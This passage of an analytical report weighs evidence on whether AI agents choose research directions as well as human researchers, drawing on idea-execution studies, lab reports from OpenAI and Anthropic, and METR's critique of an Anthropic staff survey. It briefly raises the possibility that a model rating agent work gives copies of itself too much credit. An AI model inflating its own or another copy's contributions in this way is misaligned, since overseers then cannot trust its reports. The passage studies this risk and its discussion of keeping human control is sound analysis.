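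| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their whole advantage, because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it did. One AI idea, for example, did little better than simply prompting a model to be empathetic. Poor execution of the AI ideas probably doesn't explain their larger drop, because the code for both groups received the same average score, 3.58 out of 5.

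The larger fall shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but not that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. That depends on the scores after execution. Human ideas scored 0.56 points higher overall, but with 43 projects that difference could be luck. Si and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated all 181 reviews as independent, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

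The measured difference is moderate. If reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, the average AI idea scored at about the 36th percentile of review scores for human ideas. Disagreement between reviewers moves this figure towards 50, so the real deficit may have been larger. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones choose experiments much better in TasteVal.

This study also provides the most direct record of how often human ideas fail, because it includes the failures. The average human idea scored just under 4, which the review form describes as "Ok but not good enough" for a major conference. By the same bell-curve estimate, about 17% of reviews of human ideas and 8% of reviews of AI ideas gave a score of at least 6, the lowest that favors acceptance. An evaluator who saw only the AI ideas would have concluded that the model was terrible at choosing ideas, even though most of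 the experts' ideas also scored poorly.

The scores given before execution hardly predicted those given after it, with a correlation between overall scores of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Tests such as TASTE that compare agents' choices with expert opinions of untested proposals may therefore measure something quite different from which ideas work. But all the ideas in this study were about prompting, and experts may be better at predicting results in other areas.

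### One human attempt against 150

A newer study gives nearly the opposite result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026; the title differs between versions), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small language models to behave better. They worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, shared their findings and learned the score of every method they tried.

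The score is based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each of three to five benchmarks:

improvement = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The final score is the geometric mean of these improvements (the n-th root of their product, for n benchmarks), so a method that fails to improve the model on just one benchmark scores zero. A separate check disqualifies methods that make the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

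For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search the literature and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea as written, and the researchers could not revise it after seeing a result.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. That is another sign that experienced researchers' first ideas often fail, at least by this strict standard.

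The agents' win is weaker evidence of good ideas than it looks, because they had far more attempts. There were about four human ideas per problem and roughly 150 agent methods. If every method, human or AI, had been equally likely to be the best, the winner would have come from the agents 150/154, or 97%, of the time. They would have won on all seven problems with a probability of

(150/154)⁷ ≈ 83%

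The agents could also build on what had worked, while the human ideas stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both advantages and say the result isn't a direct comparison. They think it supports dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing the choice of direction on its own. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. But in the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents did worse without varied starting directions from people. The newer study used a newer model and different problems, either of which could explain the disagreement.

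This is evidence against the claimed gap on tasks with a clear score to improve. If the agents' own starting points had been much worse than the researchers', the runs given human ideas should have done visibly better, at least early on. But the test can't show whether human ideas are useful in general, because agents in both groups had read the same literature, and those given a human idea could abandon it if another method clearly beat it after a fair try.

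### How many projects would be enough

The shadow evaluations, in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers, had neither a clear score nor a large number of attempts. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of submissions. Two independent human papers would then both fail with a probability of

0.75² ≈ 56%

Two rejections alone are weak evidence that an agent's acceptance rate is 10% rather than 25%. An agent with a 10% chance per paper would have both papers rejected 81% of the time, and an agent with a 25% chance would have both rejected 56% of the time. If the two rates were considered equally likely before the test, two rejections raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.56), or about 59%.

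The low scores make bad luck a less convincing explanation than it seems from the 56% alone, since one paper received a "reject" and the other a "strong reject". In the study by Si and colleagues, the bell-curve estimate puts about 38% of the reviews of human ideas at "clear rejection" or lower, including 17% at "strong rejection" or lower. Two projects with human ideas would both get a clear rejection or worse, with at least one strong rejection, about 10% of the time. But the estimate is only a rough guide, because it comes from four-page papers on prompting, whose reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI.

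Bad luck can get a paper rejected even when the researcher has good judgment, but the logs of the two runs show mistakes that bad luck doesn't explain, such as when an agent stops exploring on the first day with most of its money unspent. Each log also contains many decisions, although they aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause several later ones. Without logs of people working under the same conditions, we can't tell how much more often agents make such mistakes than people do.

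To distinguish a 10% success rate from a known human rate of 25%, the number of projects required is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.25 − 0.10)]² ≈ 41

The value 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of wrongly judging an equally good agent to be worse, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an agent that really is worse. With 40 projects, for example, evaluators could conclude that the agent is worse if five or fewer succeed. An agent with a 25% success rate would have five or fewer successes 4% of the time, compared with 79% for an agent with a 10% rate.

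If the human rate also has to be measured, the evaluators need about 80 projects by agents and 80 by people. Each shadow evaluation allowed $3,000 for model calls, so 80 agent projects would cost up to $240,000 at that rate, plus the cost of GPUs, reviewers and the human researchers. Grading papers instead of just counting failures reduces the number of projects required, because grades distinguish a paper that narrowly misses acceptance from a hopeless one.

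None of the 117 papers in ResearchArena was good enough for a leading conference. If the papers were independent, that result would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 2.5%. But the projects were small and cheap, and no one knows how often people would succeed with so little time and money.

### When giving up is good judgment

Even an accurate failure rate can mislead, because good researchers may fail often on purpose. Suppose 10% of ideas are good, and a full test takes 100 GPU-hours. Testing every idea fully costs 1,000 GPU-hours per success. Now suppose a five-hour pilot experiment eliminates 80% of the bad ideas but also 10% of the good ones. The average cost per idea is then

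5 + (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) × 100 = 32 GPU-hours

With pilots, only 9% of ideas succeed, so the failure rate rises from 90% to 91%. But each success takes about 356 GPU-hours (32/0.09), little more than a third of the original compute, so the researcher who runs pilots is much better at research.

Pilots do harm when they reject too many good ideas. If the pilot wrongly rejected 70% of the good ideas, only 3% of all ideas would succeed. A researcher with six ideas would then have a 17% chance of at least one success, compared with 43% using the better pilot and 47% with no pilot. The agents in the shadow evaluations had few ideas and dropped them on little evidence, so this kind of error could have greatly reduced their chance of success. In a related failure, coding errors ended some of DeepScientist's attempts before they had tested the idea.

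Records of human careers also suggest that how people respond to failure matters more than how often they fail. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed 139,091 investigators who applied for a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who eventually won a grant had failed about as many times beforehand as those who never won one, and the two groups' first applications were similar in quality. But the eventual winners improved their proposals and reapplied at shorter and shorter intervals, while the others did neither.

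Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each new attempt has several parts, and for each part the applicant either writes a new version or reuses the best one from the last *k* attempts. If *k* is too small, good parts get lost and quality stops improving. Once *k* passes a threshold, the applicant keeps what worked and rewrites the rest, so each attempt tends to be better and quicker to prepare. Winning a grant isn't the same as making a discovery, and the study didn't involve AI. Still, by the same reasoning, an agent that loses the record of its earlier attempts could keep trying without improving.

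Evaluators could check whether an agent gives up too easily by taking a random sample of the ideas it abandoned, repairing any faulty code and testing them properly. They could do the same with ideas that human researchers dropped after spending a similar amount on them. If a much larger share of the agent's abandoned ideas turned out to work, its judgment would be worse than the researchers', even if both had failed equally often.

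## Reports from AI laboratories, and the comparison with junior researchers

AI laboratories can watch agents work on real projects instead of test tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic say agents now do much of their research work while people decide what that work should be. But these companies choose the measures, collect the data and sell the models, so their reports need careful reading.

### An automated research intern

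In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include choosing which problems to work on, and people at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

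Agents do a lot of work within those limits. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Between January and July, they also became more successful at tasks of several levels of difficulty. But people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

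That figure is weaker evidence about judgment than it seems. A person who intervened could have been correcting a false conclusion, but could also have been supplying a missing file or changing their mind about the task. A human intern would probably also need some help during a day's work, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for people. An AI classifier rated the outcomes, and the success rates cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. Those tasks may be easier to check than most research, and agents tend to do better where they can check their own work.

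OpenAI also sorted its agents' output text by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that agents don't make plans. In the arithmetic project, "test whether chunking causes the errors" takes six words, while the code for the test might take hundreds of lines. An agent that chose every experiment itself would still produce mostly code.

### What Anthropic says remains for people

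OpenAI describes who makes the decisions, whereas Anthropic also compares the ability of its model, Claude, with that of people. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. It said people were still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

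In one test of execution, Claude has to speed up the training code for a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic points out that the exact multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Claude also receives a score after every attempt.

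To measure judgment, Anthropic looked at sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked it to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20%.

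Neither percentage shows whether Claude chooses better than a researcher. A second researcher, exactly as good as the first, would also usually beat the first one's known mistakes and lose to the first one's best moves. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after weak human moves and 20% after strong ones, and weak moves make up a share *b* of all moves, then

overall win rate = 0.64b + 0.20(1 − b)

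This reaches 50% only when *b* is about 68%. Mythos Preview would therefore match the researchers only if about two thirds of the researchers' moves were as poor as the selected detours, which seems unlikely. The estimate is rough because the 20% isn't a separate result for Mythos Preview and many moves are neither detours nor especially strong. Also, nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the human's step had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have turned out.

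The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments and assessed by the same kind of judge. It suggests that Claude became better at avoiding this sort of detour in about five months.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" means AL4 on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

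In the arithmetic project, a researcher working with Claude at AL3 might specify each training run and check its result before starting the next. At AL4, the researcher might ask why the model fails at four-digit sums and leave Claude to choose and run the experiments. At AL5, Claude would notice the failure itself and decide it was worth investigating.

The rise to 26% is therefore evidence that Anthropic's staff now delegate many of the decisions about which experiments to run, but not that they delegate decisions about which problems to study. Mint reports that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured, although more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, so people can hardly have approved every small decision those agents made.

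Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says its own models made the ratings. This may have introduced bias, since a model could give another copy of itself too much credit. The records could also omit decisions that people made in conversation, which would make Claude's role look larger than it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

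Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could rate a random sample of projects themselves and find out from the staff involved who made the main decisions.

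### Why a laboratory might keep the decisions

In 2026 METR also assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories. Kanke reports that METR saw no sign that any laboratory depended on agents to decide its research agenda or budget. Agents may still have influenced those decisions, for example if a manager chose which project to fund from ten ideas that Claude suggested.

A laboratory might keep these decisions for people even if agents could make them well. Someone has to answer for an expensive training run that fails, and a company can't hold an agent responsible the way it can an employee. Staff also take longer to trust an agent's judgment than its code, because they can often test code the same day but may not find out for months that a direction was bad.

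Safety is another reason to keep people in charge. OpenAI says whether to pursue AI that improves itself must depend on its ability to preserve human control. A company that worries about what its agents might do with a research budget has a good reason to withhold it, even if they choose experiments well.

Habit may also affect what staff delegate to agents. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day. Working practices can change a lot in eight months, so what staff delegate at any moment may lag behind what agents can do.

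There is also less to gain from delegating the choice of direction. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5% of a team's time, handing it to an agent saves at most 5%, while a bad choice could waste the other 95%. This reason weakens as agents take over everything else, because the remaining human decisions then limit how fast the team can work.

Still, laboratories have strong commercial reasons to delegate whatever agents do well, and they handed over coding quickly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Laboratories have been much slower to delegate decisions about direction, which is some evidence that agents are worse at them. Anthropic's statement that Claude lags in choosing goals is more direct evidence of this than the division of labour.

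A laboratory could test whether it holds back from delegating to agents because it distrusts them or because their ideas are poor. It could include agents' proposals in its planning meetings without saying who wrote each proposal. If managers chose the agents' proposals as often as those from human colleagues, poor ideas would probably not be the reason. The laboratory would then need to fund a random sample of both kinds, since managers may also misjudge which ideas will work.

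### Asking staff whether a model could replace a beginner

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4) within three months, with modest improvements to the scaffold and tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the survey's wording and the answers.

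Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question again, so the final count was 15 out of 16.

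METR objected that if all 16 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance, they would all have given the lowest answer, and Anthropic's headline result would have been the same as if they had all said 0%. METR also objected that the survey's title and opening text said it would help decide whether the model belonged at a higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought could have encouraged people to underrate the model.

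The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied that the model was more capable. Some of the 11 may have misunderstood the question too. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to enter any percentage.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a major field. METR wasn't completely independent, since Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although Anthropic requested no redactions.

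Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't measure the gap between choosing research directions and carrying out research. A junior researcher needs both skills, so a respondent could answer "no" because the model codes too unreliably, chooses poor experiments or needs too much supervision. METR also points out that AI progress could accelerate greatly if agents did all the execution while people kept control of the overall direction. No model would then have fully replaced a researcher, but the gap would matter more than it does now.

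A model can be very useful without replacing anyone. In another Anthropic survey, from March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Both surveys predate models such as Opus 5.5, which are much better at choosing experiments in TasteVal.

### How judgment changes with experience

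People who say agents resemble junior researchers usually mean that agents can do what they are told but don't yet know what is worth doing. Anthropic describes its employees' careers in these terms. New employees get a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method. The most senior employees decide what a team should build next quarter. In this report's terms, people start with execution, then take on experiment choice, and reach problem choice last.

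This describes how one company assigns work but doesn't measure how judgment develops. Junior employees may be able to choose good problems before anyone lets them, because concerns about trust and accountability can limit what they are assigned, as they do for agents. Senior researchers may also have better judgment partly because people with poor judgment left or weren't promoted. Separating learning from selection would require testing the same people repeatedly over several years.

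The comparison with junior researchers explains the gap only if people learn to carry out research earlier than they learn to choose directions. A beginner at the 20th percentile of all researchers in both skills has no gap. But a second-year doctoral student who writes code every day might be at the 60th percentile in execution and the 20th in choosing, a gap of 40 points. The invented agent, at 80 and 30, would then resemble that student, with a somewhat higher rank in both skills. Anthropic's career ladder makes the student's pattern plausible, but nobody has measured those percentiles.

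The table compares the two skill by skill. The descriptions of beginners are rough expectations, because the studies covered so far didn't test beginners and senior researchers side by side.

| Skill | Typical beginner | Current agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Competent but slow | Very fast, sometimes better than experienced people |
| Breadth of reading | Knows a small area | Know something about most fields |
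| Experiment design | Often forgets controls | Strong with a score to follow, often weak without one |
| Noticing anomalies | Often misses them | Good at tracing faults, uneven at doubting their own results |
| Knowing when to ask | Asks too early or too late | Same problem, and they miss much of what people find out |
| Learning between projects | Improves with each one | Keep only what the scaffold records |

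The first two rows show abilities beyond those of a new researcher, who couldn't speed up training code 52-fold or search the literature of a dozen fields in an afternoon. But wide reading doesn't guarantee that an agent finds the most relevant paper. In ResearchArena, for example, Claude Code wrote a paper that closely resembled an existing study it didn't cite.

How well agents design experiments depends on the setting. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 beat the best experts, which no one would expect of a beginner. In the shadow evaluations, which had no score to follow, Opus 4.8 measured personality traits by counting words, a mistake a supervisor might well see in a student's first project.

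Agents are very good at noticing some anomalies. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. But a crash is an obvious sign that something is wrong, and agents seem less reliable when the only sign is a result that looks too good. In TasteVal, even a strong model rarely repeated experiments to rule out luck.

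The best evidence on whether agents know when to ask comes from AppSci-Bench, where agents discovered fewer of a simulated client's requirements than people did. Zimmer and colleagues also saw agents stop to ask unnecessary questions. Many junior researchers make both mistakes, but they usually learn within a few months what a particular supervisor wants to hear about.

### An ordinary beginner, or a new temp every week

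One explanation for the gap is that agents are at an early stage that human researchers also go through. Reviewers in the shadow evaluations said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, and the agents went wrong later, when they had to interpret the results. Staff at Anthropic also compare agents with junior researchers. After Claude finished a piece of work in a day or two with little help, one employee said the same results from a junior colleague would have been mildly impressive.

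Agents are also improving quickly, as a promising beginner would. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the sessions. If the gap is just inexperience, it should shrink further as models improve. But Claude improved because Anthropic trained new models, so the rising scores don't show that any one model learns from doing research, as a beginner does.

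The other explanation is that agents never gain experience in the way people do. As an example, Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012, and it identified him as the author but couldn't explain how. It had apparently learned his style from published articles during training, as an experienced editor might. A model's weights are then fixed, so it is much worse at acquiring this kind of tacit knowledge about an author whose work it first sees after training.

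Lee compares an agent to an employer who hires a different temporary worker every week. Each worker arrives with good general training, spends Monday reading the previous worker's notes and leaves more on Friday. No worker develops the feel for the job that a permanent employee would have after a year, however careful the notes are. More room for notes would help only up to a point. Leading models can hold about a million tokens in working memory, and developers try to stay well below that because long contexts are expensive and make models less accurate.

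A model learns about research largely from published text, which leaves out most failures, so it may never have learned to recognize a dead end while pursuing one. An experienced researcher remembers earlier dead ends. This difference could explain poor judgment even in the first hours of a project, when an agent has had no time to forget anything.

However, notes can replace more of this experience than the comparison with temporary workers suggests. In the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, records of past experiments made Opus 5 a much better forecaster. Thousands of copies of an agent can read the same records, whereas a senior researcher can pass on only part of what they know. A developer could also train its next model on records of past projects, including failures, so experience might accumulate from one model to the next even if no single model learns on the job.

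Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The comparison with beginners fails when agents have a score to follow, because the best model already chooses experiments better than experts in that setting. It fits better when agents have to judge for themselves whether a result is convincing or a question is important. Current agents do lack accumulated experience, but how this affects their choice of research directions is unknown, because the studies so far tested agents on separate projects instead of following them from one project to the next.

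Researchers could measure that effect by giving an agent and a group of new doctoral students the same series of ten small projects in one field. The agent would keep its notes from one project to the next, and judges who didn't know the order of the projects would rate each choice of question and experiment. If the students improved and the agent didn't, the lack of lasting experience would be the better explanation. If both improved at a similar rate, the agent would look more like an ordinary beginner. A second agent that started every project without notes would show how much of any improvement came from the notes. The main practical difficulty is that students might need two years to finish the series, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.
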